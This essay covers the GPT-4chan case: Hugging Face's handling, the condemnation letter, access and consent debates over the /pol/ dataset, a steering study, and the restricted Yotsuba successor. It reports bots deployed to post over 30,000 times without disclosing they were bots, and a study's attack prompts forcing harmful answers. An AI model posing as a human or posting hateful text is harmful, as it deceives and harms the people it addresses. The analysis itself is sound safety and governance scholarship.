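Hugging Face had no detailed content policy. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, found that its 2021 terms of service banned misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything at its sole discretion. According to a tweet by Hugging Face employee Lewis Tunstall, Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, but a "gating" feature, which makes users meet conditions before downloading a model, was not ready. Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

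On 6 June the chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the company's position in the discussion that KCramer had started. After "a lot of internal debate", it had decided to keep the model as long as the model card and video warned clearly about its problems and the widget for trying it on the site was off. He thought the model could show what training on such data does and expose weaknesses in existing tests. It might also help researchers study 4chan text, some of which was already in the training data of other language models.

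Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. His statement is compatible with Tunstall's account if Kilcher had asked only about hosting the model.

The Gradient and Gorwa and Veale both report that visitors could use the widget at first, and Delangue did not say when the company turned it off. Disabling it stopped visitors from generating replies one at a time, but did little to address the critics' main worry, because a bot operator needed the download, which remained open. Several users therefore asked the company to take the weights down until gating was ready.

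Hugging Face's Paris team quickly released a first version of gating the next morning, 7 June. Delangue then told Vice that the company had blocked all downloads. It later announced that the block would stay because, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported, it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. The company, which had defended the model's research value shortly before, was now requiring a guarantee that nobody could give, because no gate can control what someone does with a file after downloading it.

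The model's page stayed online with a notice about misuse. The notice covered generating harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited", but not on sites that allow bots.

Hugging Face had counted more than 1,400 downloads by the time of the block. Kurenkov wrote that these were clearly not by academics, but the count doesn't show who downloaded the files or why. Gorwa and Veale found it unclear what the site's download figures measure, so the count may not even show how many people downloaded the files.

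The block made the model harder to find, but copies remained available elsewhere. When a user who wanted the model for research could not get it through the new gate, another user in the same discussion pointed to a copy they had made. Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, wrote on the page that he had no association with such copies, but he published checksums for the files, which are short codes that let people verify that a copy is unaltered. Checksums help protect downloaders from tampered files, but they also make unofficial copies easier to trust.

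Vee attributes the restriction to Hugging Face's terms of service, but those terms gave the company discretion and very little guidance. Gorwa and Veale describe a later content policy, from August 2022, that set standards for comments but left models and datasets to public discussion. A revision in June 2023 applied one list of restrictions to everything, and the list covered content "promoting discrimination" or hate speech. The company could have used that list against GPT-4chan much more easily than the original terms, though people could still argue over whether a model meant for detecting hate promotes it.

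### The open letter

On 21 June two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including Ring, Kurenkov and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

Liang and Reich wrote that language models can do significant harm and that AI researchers lack shared norms for developing and deploying them. They argued that researchers should still condemn clearly irresponsible acts, and that Kilcher had committed one by deceptively posting more than 30,000 times without identifying the author as a bot. They added that people had linked the board to white-supremacist violence, such as the shooting in Buffalo, New York, a month earlier. They accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect it, but wrote that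 Kilcher's deployment "does not meet any test of reasonableness".

The statement condemned the model's deployment and mentioned its release without condemning it, but some accounts described its target too broadly. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that researchers were condemning the model's creation, and Vee wrote that Liang was censuring its release. The statement made no demands of Hugging Face or of the people who had published the data.

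Liang and Reich said that norms were missing but treated a breach as obvious. These claims are less contradictory than they sound, because rules against deceiving research subjects are much older than language models. But Liang and Reich did not cite those rules or explain how to judge what is reasonable, so their statement gives little help with less clear-cut cases.

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but objected to the form of the protest. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reported his view that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The two sides were unequal, since many signatories worked for leading universities and the largest AI companies. But Kilcher had run the bots himself, so a letter about the deployment could hardly have avoided singling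 him out.

Vee asked more broadly whether an "AI community" that could set such norms exists. A few hundred credentialed researchers were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of people who use free tools and answer to no institution. The LessWrong post *Linkpost and discussion AI trained on 4chan becomes hate* connects the case to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone, so the person least worried about the consequences may go ahead even if nearly everyone else would hold back.

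Public condemnation was unlikely to restrain Kilcher. Messages on his chat server showed that he had expected criticism from AI ethics researchers, according to The Gradient. His GPT-4chan video earned him no advertising money, but it quickly became his fifth most viewed.

### Criticism of the dataset

Two of the dataset's five authors, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, signed the letter. They could do so without disowning their own work because the letter allowed for training on toxic speech. Their signatures don't show what they thought about the release of the weights. The other three were not among the names listed on 5 July, though this doesn't mean they disagreed with the letter.

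Little of the criticism in 2022 concerned the dataset itself. Kurenkov noted that it was still open to anyone, including people who might build a hateful bot in earnest, and he favoured some control over access to harmful datasets as well as models. Vee asked, without giving an answer, whether the researchers who had collected the posts shared responsibility for GPT-4chan's language with 4chan's users, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Responsibility spread that widely would be hard to act on. The researchers were further from the harm than Kilcher, who chose what to train and where to run it, but closer than the makers of general-purpose tools, because they had recommended these particular posts for training algorithms.

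A more direct objection came in 2025, when JURIST's *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* argued that collecting the posts without users' consent violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It attributes the scraping to GPT-4chan, but Papasavva and colleagues had collected the posts years before Kilcher used them. Lack of consent alone would not establish a violation, because the GDPR allows other legal grounds for using personal data and has special provisions for research. The objection also depends on which posts count as personal data. A post that publishes someone's home address clearly does, but many anonymous remarks about an election probably don't.

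## 2022 to 2026: who should have access to the data, and what later projects did with it

Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan within days of its release, but anyone could still download the posts it was trained on from Zenodo, and copies later appeared elsewhere. In June 2023 a Hugging Face user called eddsterxyz posted a 484-megabyte text extract under the title *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. Around May 2024 another user, tugayayoxeno, uploaded a 24-gigabyte compressed file under the title *4chan-pol*. The file name includes the dates the dataset covers and the word "labeled", so this is probably the whole corpus with its toxicity scores. In January 2025 the page showed no conditions for downloading it. The uploader had attached a licence that permits any use, but may not have had the right to grant one, having neither written nor collected the posts. These copies would remain available even if Papasavva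 and colleagues closed the Zenodo download.

### Arguments for open hosting

Open data lets other people check results. 4chan has deleted the original threads, so a researcher who doubts a finding about /pol/ in 2017 needs the same saved posts to test it.

Open access also helps groups with little money. Few students or small universities could run a crawler for more than three years, and an approval process tends to favour people from well-known institutions. Somebody also has to read the applications, possibly for decades. If the people responsible change jobs and stop answering, new applicants can't get the data.

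A third argument is that restricting one copy achieves little when the same posts are available elsewhere. Unofficial archives already held many of them in 2020, and *Data for The Generally Curious*, the University of Amsterdam's collection of 13.7 million replies, is also on Zenodo. This argument is hard to reconcile with the reasons for releasing the larger dataset, whose posts *Raiders of the Lost Kek* describes as "otherwise inaccessible". If the release gave researchers posts they could not easily get before, it also gave them to everyone else.

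### What registration would have changed

In the discussion KCramer opened, Oakden-Rayner proposed a middle course: sharing the GPT-4chan model through a registration platform, the way medical researchers often share sensitive data. Applicants to these platforms describe their project and sign a data-use agreement. Oakden-Rayner's examples were The Cancer Imaging Archive and MIMIC, a database of hospital records whose users must first pass a course in research ethics. The proposal would work the same way for the posts.

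AI researchers already used lighter access restrictions, as Kurenkov noted in The Gradient. Users of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, agree to terms of access. People requesting ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hateful and harmless statements, fill in a form about how they intend to use it. By 2020, OpenAI had also limited access to a language model because of what it might write, releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

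Registration might not have kept Kilcher from getting the posts, since he first planned a research paper and could honestly have described one. But a signed agreement could have barred users from deploying a trained model on people who had not consented, and from giving its weights to anyone who had not registered. Kilcher might well have kept to such terms, or dropped the project, because he worked under his own name, had a reputation to lose, and had shown some willingness to consult by contacting Hugging Face before the release.

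He could also have obtained posts without them. At the board's earlier rate of posting, a crawler would have gathered some 10 million posts in three months, about as long as his project took. The Amsterdam collection was bigger, and he could have used it without running a crawler. Nobody has tested how many posts it takes to train a model like GPT-J to imitate the board, but 10 million is probably plenty.

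Later hobbyists found other data. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, announced two models with 8 and 24 billion weights. Their training data comes from 4chan boards other than /pol/, and most of the posts are from 2023. An anonymous harasser with some technical skill had other sources from the start, so registration would probably have worked best on someone like Kilcher, whom the dataset's owners could identify and hold to a promise.

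### Consent is a separate problem

People who posted on /pol/ in 2016 could expect 4chan to delete their threads within days of the threads leaving the board. They knew, or could have known, that unofficial archives might keep copies, but probably few expected their posts to end up in a university dataset with a permanent identifier. Researchers could not in practice ask their permission, because 4chan provides no way to contact anonymous users.

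Besides the text of a post, each record can include the time of posting, a country, a poster ID, a tripcode and the fingerprint of an attached picture. A user who kept one tripcode for a year and mentioned a workplace once may have made the whole year's posts traceable to them. The picture's fingerprint can link a post to the same file elsewhere on the web, perhaps on an account under the poster's real name.

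Restricting these fields is the main way to protect posters, and *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan Using Deep Learning* (Bermudez-Villalva et al., 2025) leaves them out of its open dataset. But doing so would not have hindered Kilcher, who apparently trained his model without them. Preventing another GPT-4chan would mean restricting the text of the posts.

Neither measure amounts to consent. People who never agreed to have their posts published have not agreed to let approved researchers read them either, though fewer people will see them. Victims of doxing are worse off, because their names and addresses are in the text of the posts, which every useful version of the dataset keeps. Registration would help them somewhat by keeping casual readers out. Deleting the details would help more, but someone would have to find those details among 134.5 million posts.

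### Using /pol/ to make a model less toxic

Four Harvard researchers used the corpus in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) to ask whether developers are right to filter toxic text out of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. They suspected that it is easier to stop a model from producing toxic text if it has seen more of it in pretraining.

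Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a list of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity may correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept $i$ as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

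where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Pushing a model away from a highly entangled concept also disturbs whatever shares its direction.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial features into 4 dimensions. When the training data contained few examples of a feature, its entanglement was high. As they added examples, its entanglement fell towards the level of the other features. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on filtered text will represent it less distinctly, entangled with harmless concepts.

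They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The training data for every version included the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text. The share of /pol/ posts varied between versions, from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

To look for the concept of toxicity, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate toxic from harmless statements using the activations of each model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% /pol/ posts than in the one trained with none. But the model trained with /pol/ posts also had more heads on which the probes did very well, and those heads matter for the next step.

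That step is steering, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Li and colleagues picked 30 heads and shifted their activations away from toxicity as the model generated text. They tested three strengths of steering on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen, which contains statements about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains unfinished sentences that models tend to complete with toxic text. Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100.

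| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| With 10% /pol/ | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| With 10% /pol/ | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| With 10% /pol/ | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
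| With 10% /pol/ | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the /pol/ posts made the model more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score was less than half that of the clean model, with almost no increase in loss (the measure of how badly a model predicts text). When /pol/ posts made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit shrank, though the steered models remained less toxic than the clean one.

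Strong steering brought toxicity close to zero on ToxiGen but damaged the /pol/ model. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token fell, on average, to a little over half its earlier value. In the clean model, that probability fell by only about a quarter under the same setting. This fits poorly with the explanation, because steering a less entangled concept should do less damage, but the same setting may have steered the /pol/ model more strongly.

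Comparing models at similar loss is therefore fairer. On ToxiGen, the /pol/ model still does much better, scoring 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, compared with 19.82 at 2.88 for the clean model. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the corresponding scores are 14.28 and 13.33, so most of the advantage disappears. The result looks solid for statements about minorities but much less so for toxicity in general.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on the 10% model, which scored 27.45 on ToxiGen afterwards, compared with 38.86 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples left a much smaller gap, with 37.62 for the 10% model and 39.27 for the clean one. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model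 and 46% against the clean model, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance.

The paper overstates its findings when it claims a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. The models are very small by current standards, and two runs each are too few to show much about how results vary. Adding the posts hardly changed general ability, but these models scored only 31 to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gets 25%, so they had little ability to lose. No model was trained with an equal amount of harmless forum posts, which would show whether toxicity or just informal conversation made the difference. Since Perspective misses much coded hate, a model that has learned /pol/ slang could also appear less toxic than it is.

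Li and colleagues also describe the 4chan data as "(almost) completely toxic", but only 37% of the posts score above 0.5 for toxicity in the dataset's own labels. By that measure, the best mixture contained closer to 4% toxic posts than 10%. The comparison between models is still valid, but a developer who took the 10% figure literally and added only hateful posts would be using a much higher proportion of toxic posts than Li and colleagues did.

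The study is good evidence that the corpus is useful for safety research. It is weaker evidence that the corpus must be open to everyone, because four researchers at Harvard would surely have passed a registration check. Open access matters more to people without such an affiliation who want to repeat the work.

### Yotsuba: the same idea with restrictions

frzr-labs calls Yotsuba, its 2026 model based on Qwen, an "improved re-implementation" of GPT-4chan's concept, and trained it on more than 2 million threads from the corpus. Yotsuba writes whole threads in a simple tagged format, with numbered posts and marked replies, so that other software can read them easily. Like GPT-4chan, it never saw the pictures that many threads revolve around, and its developers suspect that this makes its writing less coherent.

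On CrowS-Pairs, a test of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, Yotsuba scored 68.87%, compared with 66.49% for Qwen. That is a small increase for a model trained on /pol/, and the test is probably a poor measure of how hateful Yotsuba's posts are.

frzr-labs gives the weights only to applicants it can verify as legitimate researchers, institutions or safety teams, and decides case by case. The same rule covers its reformatted copy of the dataset, which keeps the text and the order of replies but renumbers the posts and drops the other fields. This protects posters better than the original while remaining useful for studying conversations. The text itself is uncensored, so any personal details in it are still there.

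| | GPT-4chan, 2022 | Yotsuba, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could get the weights | Anyone for four days, then nobody officially | Approved applicants |
| Rules on posting its output | Advice to set strict limits first | Forbidden unless the readers have consented |
| Trying it without the weights | Public demo | Demo website |

Hugging Face counted 6 downloads of Yotsuba and 23 of the data in one month of 2026, compared with more than 1,400 of GPT-4chan in its first days. The access gate explains some of the difference, but a popular video also promoted GPT-4chan.

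frzr-labs has also released a steering probe for Yotsuba, again only to approved applicants. It is meant to suppress hate speech while leaving swearing and political argument alone, a narrower target than the toxicity that Li and colleagues measured. Its developers trained it on two general hate-speech datasets and warn that it may miss the board's coded language or mistake discussion of identity for hate. They give no figures for how well it works.

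### What the licence can enforce

Yotsuba's terms address nearly everything Kilcher did on /pol/. According to frzr-labs, users may not post the model's output in public, by hand or automatically, or let the model interact with people, unless everyone concerned has seen and acknowledged a warning. Read literally, this would also stop a researcher from printing sample output in a freely available paper. v2ray took the opposite approach with its models. The announcement limits them to research, but the larger one, *GPT4chan-24B*, comes with the MIT licence, which allows practically any use.

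Yotsuba's licence is a custom version of OpenRAIL-M, one of a family of licences that let people use and share a model but forbid certain uses. According to the preamble of a related licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, the restrictions are meant to let the licensor act against misuse. Anyone who passes on a model under OpenRAIL-M must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in the new agreement. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that they must make the restrictions enforceable but need not enforce them, and that the wording leaves unclear who could enforce them.

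A licence gives frzr-labs grounds to sue a user who breaks it, or to ask a website to remove a copy. It probably also deters universities and companies, which have lawyers and reputations. But frzr-labs would first have to discover the breach, and it is hard to tell from a short hateful post which model wrote it. Someone who finds a leaked copy may also never have agreed to the licence.

Yotsuba's model card forbids sending the weights to anyone "without their prior consent". This protects people from receiving the model unawares, but it lets an approved user give a copy to a harasser who asks for one, so the rule seems weaker than was presumably intended. The case-by-case approval is supposed to keep the weights from such people, but it only works if everyone frzr-labs approves is as careful as frzr-labs.
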